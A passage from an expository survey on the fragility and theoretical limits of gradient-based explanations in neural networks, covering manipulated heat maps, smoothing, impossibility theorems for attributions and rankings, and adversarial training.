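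Suppose that all data satisfy x₁ = x₂. The functions x₁ and 101x₁ − 100x₂ then agree on every data point. At (3, 3), for example, both equal 3. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (101, −100). According to the first gradient, only x₁ matters, while according to the second, both features have large effects in opposite directions. Each gradient is faithful to its function, because the functions differ away from the data. At (3.00, 3.01), the first function still equals 3, but the second equals 2.

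The same example shows how a random seed affects an explanation. Suppose we fit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to these data by gradient descent, where the correct answer is the common value of the two features. Every example has equal entries, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its random starting value. Starting weights of (0.3, −0.5) end at (0.9, 0.1), while (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both models fit the data perfectly, but their weights rank the features in opposite orders. The explanation depends on the seed even though the theory of training is complete in this case. The theory also suggests a remedy, since starting both weights at zero always gives (0.5, 0.5).

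Anders and colleagues show how a bank could exploit the free directions. Its lending model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and then adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the model's score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, so the explanation suggests that the decision is based on finances.

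The same manipulation works on neural networks. Anders and colleagues trained altered networks on three sets of small images so that every heat map would show the number 42. The maps' structural similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered network distorted the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated-gradients maps at once.

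Their remedy is to project the explanation onto the manifold, keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the data. When x₁ = x₂, both (1, 0) and (101, −100) project to (0.5, 0.5). In the lending example, both versions of the model project to about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, so the discrimination becomes visible again. In the image experiments, the projected maps of the original and altered networks looked much alike. Projected maps were also considerably harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who targeted them directly.

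Projection requires knowing where the manifold lies. For the simpler image sets, Anders and colleagues estimated it by fitting a flat plane through each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the neighbours were too far apart, so they trained a separate network to learn the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They say that doing this for ImageNet is challenging and takes a lot of computation. An error in the estimate would also leave some of the free directions in the explanation.

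Projection has another drawback that better estimates would not remove. The function x₁ does not depend on x₂, but its projected explanation gives x₂ half the credit. It correctly describes how the output varies across real data, but it cannot show which of two interchangeable features the model uses. Anyone who expects the features to stop varying together in future data needs that information.

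### Scores that shift while the probabilities stay put

A gradient map can change even if the model's probabilities are the same for every possible input, including inputs far from the data. A classifier turns its class scores f₁, …, f_C into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i = e^{f_i} / (e^{f_1} + … + e^{f_C})

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function q(x) to all the class scores doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies every term in the softmax by e^{q(x)}, which cancels. But it changes the gradient of each score from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇q. If q is 50 times the brightness of the seventh pixel, for example, that pixel will probably dominate the gradient map for every class.

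*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a VGG19 network. After the alteration, heat maps computed from the scores consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while those computed from the probabilities did not change. Explanation software usually uses the scores. Using probabilities instead, or the difference between two classes' scores, prevents this particular manipulation because q cancels.

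The switch does not make gradients trustworthy in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a fine ripple, ε · sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. The ripple is steep despite its tiny height because it is so narrow, which is another example of high curvature.

These constructions prove only that bad functions exist. Ordinary training might rarely find them, and the gradient maps of ordinary networks tend to look structured. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why they do, since the classification task doesn't require structured gradients. They suggest that the class scores also contain an implicit model of what images in each class look like, and that the gradient map reflects this model more than how the network tells classes apart. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection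 of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra objective that improved the implicit model. The gradient maps then better identified pixels that the network could do without, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. An objective that made the implicit model worse also made the maps worse.

Srinivas and Fleuret could not say why ordinary training produces a decent implicit model. The argument from missing theory is partly right here, because the proofs establish only what a network's explanations could be like. Establishing what they are usually like would require an account of training.

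### What a smoothed explanation describes

If sharp bends make explanations jump, one response is to smooth the explanation without changing the network. Dombrowski and colleagues did this by computing the heat map from a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, at β around 1. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were much harder to attack directly. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network, one for each noisy copy of the image, while the softplus copy needed one. For a one-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent if the noise has a suitable distribution.

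Both methods explain a function other than the deployed one. For SmoothGrad this follows from a short identity, with z as the random noise:

E[∇f(x + z)] = ∇E[f(x + z)]

The left side is SmoothGrad's map, and the right side is the ordinary gradient of a blurred network whose output at x is the average of f over the noise. The map therefore explains the blurred network exactly but f only approximately. In the max example, the function with β = 1 outputs 1.69 where the original outputs 1.00. At (2, 1), far from the kink, it gives x₂ more than a quarter of the credit, although the original does not depend on x₂ there.

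Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the difference the explanation gap and define it as the squared distance between the gradients of the two functions, summed over the data. They estimate it by comparing the amount of fine detail in the maps. On a ReLU network trained on a small subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient map scored 0.390 for fine detail and SmoothGrad scored 0.286, a gap of 0.104. A network trained with softplus scored 0.202 without any smoothing afterwards, so it had no gap. This suggests that making the model smooth is better than smoothing its explanation. However, the estimate is crude, because two maps can contain equal amounts of detail in different places.

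Smoothing also makes explanations depend less on the training data. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures and compared their gradient maps for the same test images. Smoothing raised the maps' structural similarity from 0.163 to 0.227. It also raised the overlap between the 500 most important pixels in each map from 6% to 12% of all pixels in either set. Most of the important pixels still differed between the two networks.

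Ye and Farnia also prove that more noise lowers an upper bound on this kind of instability but raises an upper bound on the distance from the original gradient, in proportion to the noise. Their measurements on two image collections followed the same pattern. As the noise grows without limit, the bound on instability approaches zero, but an explanation that was the same for every input would be just as stable.

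Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They also conclude that a robust model automatically gives robust explanations. For gradient maps, this holds only if "robust" means that the model's gradient changes slowly as well as its output. The output of max(x₁, x₂) never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, but its gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when x₂ overtakes x₁. Training that only protects predictions may therefore leave the explanations fragile.

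Whether smoothing counts as a repair depends on the question. A doctor may want to know which regions of an X-ray matter across the slightly different images the same scanner could have produced. Averaging over those images can tell her, provided that the noise used for smoothing resembles the scanner's. An auditor who wants to know what the deployed network did with one particular X-ray needs the unsmoothed function, even if its explanation looks jagged.

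## Proofs that limit what any explanation can do

Smoothing makes an explanation more stable by changing what it describes. Researchers have since proved, more generally, that some properties people want from explanations cannot all hold at once, however well anyone understands the model. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the data or the question, and people who can do without one of the properties can avoid the limit it sets.

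The word "complete" has two meanings in research on explanations. In work on attribution scores, it means that the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline, which is called additive completeness here. In work on rankings, it means that the explanation puts every pair of features in order, which is called a full ranking here. An explanation can have one property without the other. If the output changes by 1, scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 have additive completeness but don't give a full ranking, because two features tie. Doubling scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 keeps the full ranking, but the scores then sum to 2 instead of 1.

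### Scores that fit every answer

Suppose that a lending model's output depends only on an applicant's credit score x, on a scale where hers is 1 and the baseline is 0. The model might be any of these:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = min(2x, 1)

f₃(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 for this applicant. SHAP and integrated gradients have to account for the whole rise, so they give the credit score an attribution of 1 in every case. But a slightly higher credit score would help her under f₁, make no difference under f₂ and hurt her under f₃.

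*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this happens for any method with additive completeness and linearity. Here, a method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

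The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value. She sees only the attribution and must decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let specificity be her chance of recognising the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it, and sensitivity her chance of recognising the second. Then

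specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves ½ for both, so the attribution guarantees her nothing better than a coin toss.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight on values outside the small range around the input, as a black image or a single distant training example does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear shape further away, as ReLU networks can. Additive completeness then makes the attribution depend on the output at the baseline, which the behaviour near the input does not constrain, so every local behaviour is compatible with every score. For example, changing f₃ near 0 so that it starts at −4 raises the attribution from 1 to 5 but leaves the function unchanged near 1.

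Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks. The first is telling whether the output is sensitive to tiny changes in a feature. The second, called recourse, is finding out whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a better result. The third is detecting spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that ought not to affect the diagnosis. They also object to the inference, made in a study of cancer trials, that Shapley values near zero mean an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result.

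Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient answers the question perfectly if the range of changes is small enough. In the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 misses the rise that integrated gradients accounts for, but it correctly predicts that a small change would not affect the output. Which explanation is better depends on what the user wants to know.

Deng and colleagues assume that only one attribution is truly faithful, so they infer from the disagreements between attribution methods that some of the methods must be unfaithful. That assumption looks doubtful if different questions need different scores. They also count it in SHAP's favour that only Shapley values satisfy a certain set of axioms. But one of those axioms, additive completeness, is part of what makes the scores uninformative about recourse.

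A related proof bears directly on fragility. Fokkema and colleagues showed in 2022, as Bilodeau and colleagues report, that attribution methods whose scores vary continuously can fail at recourse where the right advice switches direction. Under f₃, raising the credit score helps an applicant at 0.49 and hurts one at 0.51. An explanation that advises both correctly has to change abruptly between them, so a steady explanation gives one of them bad advice.

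Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem extends beyond the worst-case models covered by the theorem. First, they prove that it arises in a very simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections, and checked attribution methods against the effect of moving single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

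The result for images is less serious than it sounds, because these tests treated each pixel as a separate feature. A single pixel rarely affects a classifier much, and people tend to read a heat map by region.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to decide exactly what they want to know and then find out by running the model. To learn whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, one can alter the watermark and see. Suppose that the model has Lipschitz constant L, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε when one feature moves by up to δ. With n random trials she never raises a false alarm, and she detects a real dependence with probability

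1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten features require roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90%. Attributions remain uninformative even if the user knows L, so running the model supplies information that the scores leave out.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

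Many users care less about the exact scores than about which feature comes first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that retraining might produce. Caraker and colleagues call it complete if it is a full ranking, one without ties. (They also describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

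They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and full if the models have the Rashomon property. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Models have this property if, for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. In practice, the interesting case is when both models are about equally accurate.

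The proof is four lines long. Suppose model f ranks income above debt, and model f′ ranks debt above income. A full ranking must put one above the other, say income above debt. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income above debt for f′. But a ranking faithful to f′ must put debt above income, a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

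This follows almost immediately from the definitions, since one ranking can't agree with two models that disagree. It matters in practice only if ordinary training produces both kinds of model. If two features play exactly the same role in the data, swapping them inside a model gives another model that is just as accurate but has their importances reversed. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, each order should occur half the time. The two-feature example with x₁ = x₂ is a simple case, in which the random starting weights decided which feature ranked first.

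Real features are seldom interchangeable. Let Δ be the difference between two features' average importances over many retrainings, and σ the standard deviation of that difference across retrainings. The less common order appears with probability of about Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 16% when Δ equals σ and 2% when Δ is twice σ. Caraker and colleagues tested the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, and it fitted well when Δ/σ was above 0.5. Below that, it predicted that the less common order would appear 40% of the time, but they measured 18%, so even features of similar importance usually keep the same order.

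Their main illustration is a lending model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. In the illustration, income comes first in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt ratio in the other half, so the letter that an applicant receives depends on the random seed. Their measurements are more varied:

- In synthetic data where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, their order switched 8% of the time.
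- In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the top reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models one used for 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants.
- In data on 32,581 loans from the company Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other.

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 switched order in more than 10% of the models, and 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. A single such pair makes a dataset count as unstable, so the figure does not mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. It also depends heavily on the number of features. Of the datasets with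 fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair close to the threshold. But chance can also push a fairly stable pair over it. They calculate that a pair that switches 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, at least one would count as unstable about 90% of the time. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

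The survey used only tree models, but neural networks may well be worse. On a dataset of breast tumour measurements, 87% of feature pairs switched order more than 10% of the time across 20 small neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. The XGBoost figure fell to 23% when every model had the same training and test data. When SHAP was recomputed for a single neural network with different random samples, only 11% of pairs switched that often, so most of the instability came from retraining.

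The impossibility theorem applies to any kind of model with the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues also derive bounds on the ratio of the dominant feature's importance to that of the other features in its correlated group, but these hold only for particular kinds of model. For random forests, whose trees train independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. For Lasso, a linear method that they treat as keeping one feature of each correlated group and dropping the others, it is infinite. For boosted trees such as XGBoost's, it is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. For neural networks they have no formula, only a result that applies if training happens to make one feature dominant.

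Even for boosted trees the formula is rough. The measured ratios below compare how often the trees split on each feature.

| Correlation ρ | Predicted ratio | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

A correction factor improves the fit for trees with one split. None of this can be used to predict how unstable a neural network's explanations will be.

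As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose giving up the full ranking. They train many models, average each feature's importance over them, and report two features as tied if the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. On synthetic data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of switches within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. Difficult pairs need more models. Two tumour measurements, perimeter and area, switched order 45% of the time in single models and still 30% of the time in averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report no switches in averages of 50, but they trained only 50 models in all, so they apparently had just one such average. By their own formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

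An average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may not be what the user wants to know. If a bank uses one model to reject an applicant, an average over 24 others it never used will not tell her why. Caraker and colleagues accept this. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend using that model's own scores, with a warning about instability.

The theorem helps explain why Watson and colleagues could tell retrained networks apart by their explanations. It does not cover small changes to the input, so it does not help explain why Ghorbani and colleagues could move the heat map of a fixed network.

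### Explanations shorter than the model

An explanation is supposed to be simpler than the thing it explains. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. His basic result is that

if K(g) < K(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for some input x.

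If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function and would have the same shortest program.

So any stand-in simpler than the model is wrong somewhere, but the result doesn't show where or by how much. For example, the function x₁ matches 101x₁ − 100x₂ exactly on data where x₁ = x₂, and is wrong only elsewhere. Rao also shows that an explanation for a limited region can be much simpler than one for all inputs. Over the whole input space, with a bounded Lipschitz constant, the complexity needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features. He concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once.

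Rao's result leaves open an obvious way out, which is to replace a complicated model with a simple one that works equally well. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, show when this is impossible. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The task is complex.
- The AI performs well.
- The explanation is short enough for a person to understand.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that one can compute the AI's output probabilities from it to any precision.

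Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the AI gives to the right output y for input x, and let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, the inequality is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ ≥ C(y|x).

The first term is the number of extra bits needed to pick out the right output given the AI's probabilities. It is small when the AI performs well. The idea behind the inequality is that the explanation and these extra bits together make up a program that produces the right output, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program. If the task is complex and the AI performs well, the explanation has to be long.

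A model might memorise a million random seven-digit telephone numbers and always give the right one. Specifying each number takes about 23 bits. If we treat the whole list of names as a single input, a completely faithful explanation needs about 23 million bits, or about three million characters of plain text, so in effect it has to contain the telephone book. Yet "the model looks up the name in a list it has memorised" is short, true and useful. The theorem does not apply to this explanation because nobody could compute the numbers from it. Heat maps and most other explanations in use are partial in the same way.

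Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's own code and weights are a completely faithful explanation, but far too long. A small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. A person reading English text nonstop would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take 14 years.

The inequality is weaker for single decisions. If an image classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, the right label takes only about 10 bits to write down, so C(y|x) is never much more than that. The theorem then puts almost no limit on how short an explanation of one classification can be, and most experiments on fragility concern explanations of this kind. Complexity that comes purely from chance doesn't require a long explanation either. A record of 1,000 coin tosses is complex, but "each side has probability ½" is a short and completely faithful account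 of the best possible predictor.

Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can compute how complex a real task is. They hypothesize that language tasks are complex enough for the theorem to matter, based on the long failure of smaller programs to write good text. They also leave open how short an approximately faithful explanation could be.

### What better theory could still change

Someone who knew every weight and understood training perfectly would still face all of these limits. Much of the difficulty comes from the question being asked. "Does income matter more than debt?" may have no stable answer across equally good models, though it has a definite answer for the model a bank used. A score that measures how far a model's output rose from a baseline can't also show an applicant what to do next. And a short account of everything a capable model does may not exist.

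Theory could still ease some of the limits by narrowing the range of models that users have to consider. Bilodeau and colleagues assume a rich class of models and say that stronger assumptions about the data or the training could avoid their theorem's limits. For instance, all the methods they test recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly. They suspect that gradients did better on tabular data because the networks had learned simpler functions there. If a certain kind of training were proved to produce nearly linear models, users would know when they could rely on the scores.

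A good theory could predict how often retraining will produce each ranking of two features. It could also lead to a training procedure that always gives the same result, as starting both weights at zero did in the two-feature example. A procedure that always ranked income first would make the ranking repeatable, but equally accurate models that rank debt first would still exist.

Some of the fragility does come from ignorance. When a heat map changes after a slight change to an image, users often cannot tell whether the basis for the network's output has changed too. Researchers generally cannot predict how sharply a trained network's output will curve, or how the network will behave on inputs far from its training data. These questions have definite answers for each network, even if the answers take a lot of computation to find. Research on circuits faces both kinds of difficulty, since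 several circuits may account for the same behaviour.

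## Experiments that train models to be robust

Researchers can test whether robust models have robust explanations by training the same network on the same data in two ways, one of which makes its predictions harder to change, and comparing the explanations. This is the closest thing to a causal test of the third claim, that theory could yield robust models and, with them, robust explanations. It doesn't test whether theory could yield robust models, because most of the robust models came from a brute-force method that needs no theory of how networks decide.

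### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that a small change to each example can cause:

min_θ E[ max_δ ℒ(x + δ, y; θ) ], with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel.

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, δ for the change to the image x, and E for the average over the data. The usual way to search for the worst change is projected gradient descent, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, call the de facto standard. Bhusal and colleagues set it out step by step:

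1. Add a small random change to the image, no larger than ε at any pixel.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss would respond to a further change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved by more than ε or left the valid range of brightness.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, update the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

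Bhusal and colleagues used 40 repetitions for small images, which makes each weight update take about 40 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues reduced the total computation for adversarial training by 8–25% by starting with a period of ordinary training, and the resulting networks were about as robust or more so.

How robust a network is depends on how large a change the attacker may make. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same design on CIFAR-10 in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. On unaltered pictures, the ordinary network had 95% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 91%. They measured a change by its Euclidean length, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At a length of 0.25, accuracy was 2% for the ordinary network and 80% for the adversarially trained one.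 At 0.5 it was 0% and 65%, and at 2 the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 3%. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each colour value by about 2 of 256 levels, so a network that fails on a third of such pictures is still fragile by human standards.

Adversarial training can also work poorly. On ImageNette, a set of ten easy classes from ImageNet, Bhusal and colleagues used it to raise accuracy under attack from 1.6% to only 12.2%, little better than the score of about 10% from giving every picture the same label. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 96.3% to 70.8%.

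Researchers define what a robust model is in the training objective, then train a model to meet that definition. Wang and colleagues complain that research has concentrated on better algorithms and paid comparatively little attention to what makes networks vulnerable. Researchers have therefore been able to train models that are robust in a limited way without a theory of how networks decide. This doesn't settle whether such a theory could make models much more robust.

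### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The best-known account of why ordinary networks are so easy to fool blames the data more than the training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has done his worst:

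useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robust: E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a faint texture has the value +0.1 in every picture of a dog and −0.1 in every picture of a cat. It predicts the animal perfectly, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.2 can make every dog look like a cat to the network. The shape of the ears, with a value of +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, would still distinguish them after the same attack. Ordinary training rewards using both features because both lower the loss.

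Ilyas and colleagues relabelled a training set to show that real pictures contain useful but fragile features. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they picked a target class, altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with their true labels.

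Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on pictures that they had changed imperceptibly and relabelled with a target class. If the new labels had nothing to do with the pictures, the network should have scored about 10% on unmodified pictures. It scored 63.3% when the target classes were picked at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harsher version, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so that every dog might be labelled a cat. A network that had learned visible shapes would then have called real dogs cats and got almost everything wrong, but this one still scored 43.7%. The imperceptible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class.

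Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust network. The vulnerability therefore depends on the features in the training data as well as on the training procedure.

This evidence has held up fairly well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts how several research groups, some of them sceptical at first, replicated and extended the results. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the account is incomplete, since another researcher, Nakkiran, had constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) denies that the fragile features are truly useful, proposing that a useful feature must help under several different ways of learning. This objection matters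 for whether such features are real properties of dogs and cats, but less for explanations, which have to describe what the network in question uses.

If an ordinary network relies partly on patterns that people cannot see, a faithful heat map has to show those patterns and will look noisy to people. A cleaner map would have to leave them out. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect explanations of such models to be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that the models have to change. On this view, the problem comes from what the network has learned, and would remain even if researchers understood the network perfectly.

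### Clearer gradients at a price

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) noticed that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful than those of ordinary networks and show structures from the picture. They called this an unexpected benefit, since the training objective contains no term for it.

They also proved that, in a fairly simple setting, a classifier has to give up some accuracy to become robust. For example, suppose one feature equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases, and 900 other features each equal 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of the 900 barely helps predict the label, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can reverse that average, which cuts accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses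 only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, because test sets contain hardly any images from different classes that are similar enough for a small change to confuse them. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images should therefore exist. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. If this is right, the accuracy lost in practice comes from the limits of current training methods, and better theory might help recover it.

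### Distance to the boundary and resemblance to the picture

Why should a robust network have a clearer gradient map? Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, answer this exactly for a linear classifier, which picks one class if w·x is positive and the other if it is negative. The distance from an input x to the decision boundary is

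ρ(x) = |w·x| / ‖w‖.

To measure how closely the gradient map resembles the input, they define the alignment

α(x) = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

The gradient of w·x is w, so the two formulas are the same. For w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), w·x is 10 and the length of w is 5, so the distance and the alignment both equal 2. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.8, −0.6), which is 2 away from x. If w pointed in the same direction as x, the distance would reach its maximum of √5, about 2.24, and the gradient map would be a scaled copy of the input.

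The link between alignment and distance to the boundary weakens when the classifier has a bias. If the score is w·x + 5, the distance rises to 15/5 = 3 while the alignment stays at 2. The score of a ReLU network is likewise the sum of x·∇f(x) and a contribution from the biases. With many classes, the link weakens further because the distance depends on the difference between two classes' gradients, and a heat map normally shows only one of them. The gradient can also change between the input and the boundary.

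To test how well the link holds, Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using penalties of different strengths on the size of the loss gradient to make predictions more robust. They also trained 16 networks on handwritten digits the same way. On both datasets, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary, although it levelled off for the digits. Within a single network, distance and alignment were closely correlated across digits but showed no visible correlation across ImageNet images. More robust networks therefore tend to have clearer maps overall, but the robustness of a single prediction is a poor guide to the clarity of its map.

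Alignment is also different from explanation robustness. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so its gradient map is stable whether or not it resembles the image. Alignment also depends on how pixel values are encoded, so shifting every input by a constant, as Kindermans and colleagues did, can change it.

### Flatter boundaries and direct penalties

The curvature theorem gives a better reason to expect stability. If training makes the network's output bend less sharply, its gradient can turn less. Paiton and colleagues tested whether adversarial training has this effect. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. For 50 of the images, they also calculated how sharply the boundary curved at those points.

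Paiton and colleagues found that after adversarial training, decision boundaries (the surfaces on which two classes have equal scores) were flatter and further from the pictures. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's architecture or test accuracy did, so two networks can have similar accuracy and very different geometry. The study did not test any explanations, and a gradient map depends on how the score behaves at the picture itself, not at the boundary. The result therefore makes steadier maps more likely but doesn't establish them.

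Dombrowski and colleagues went after the explanations directly in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. A version of the curvature theorem, stated in terms of the network's second derivatives, suggested three changes to training. Weight decay keeps the weights small, softplus replaces ReLU from the start, and a curvature penalty adds the squared second derivatives to the loss:

ℒ = ℒ₀ + ζ · Σ ‖H(x)‖²

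Here H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives at x, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing all of H(x) would take one backward pass per pixel. Dombrowski and colleagues instead multiplied it by a random vector, which takes only one extra pass. On average, the squared norm of the product equals the squared norm of H(x).

They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, added random noise of 2.5% of the pixel range to each test picture, and correlated the gradient maps before and after. A selection of their results shows what each change costs:

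| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalties | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, moderate weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| ReLU, strong weight decay | 81.4% | 0.64 |
| Softplus (β = 10), no penalties | 85.6% | 0.34 |
| Softplus (β = 10), ζ = 0.00001 | 85.6% | 0.84 |
| Softplus (β = 10), ζ = 0.01 | 80.1% | 0.94 |

The curvature penalty raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84 without reducing accuracy. In a network that combined all three changes, the correlation also rose for other methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which was already steady.

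This is the clearest case of theory leading to more robust explanations. But the theory is a general fact about smooth functions, which Dombrowski and colleagues could apply without knowing what their networks had learned. Their test was also mild, because they used random noise instead of searching for the worst change.

### Attacks on the explanations of robust models

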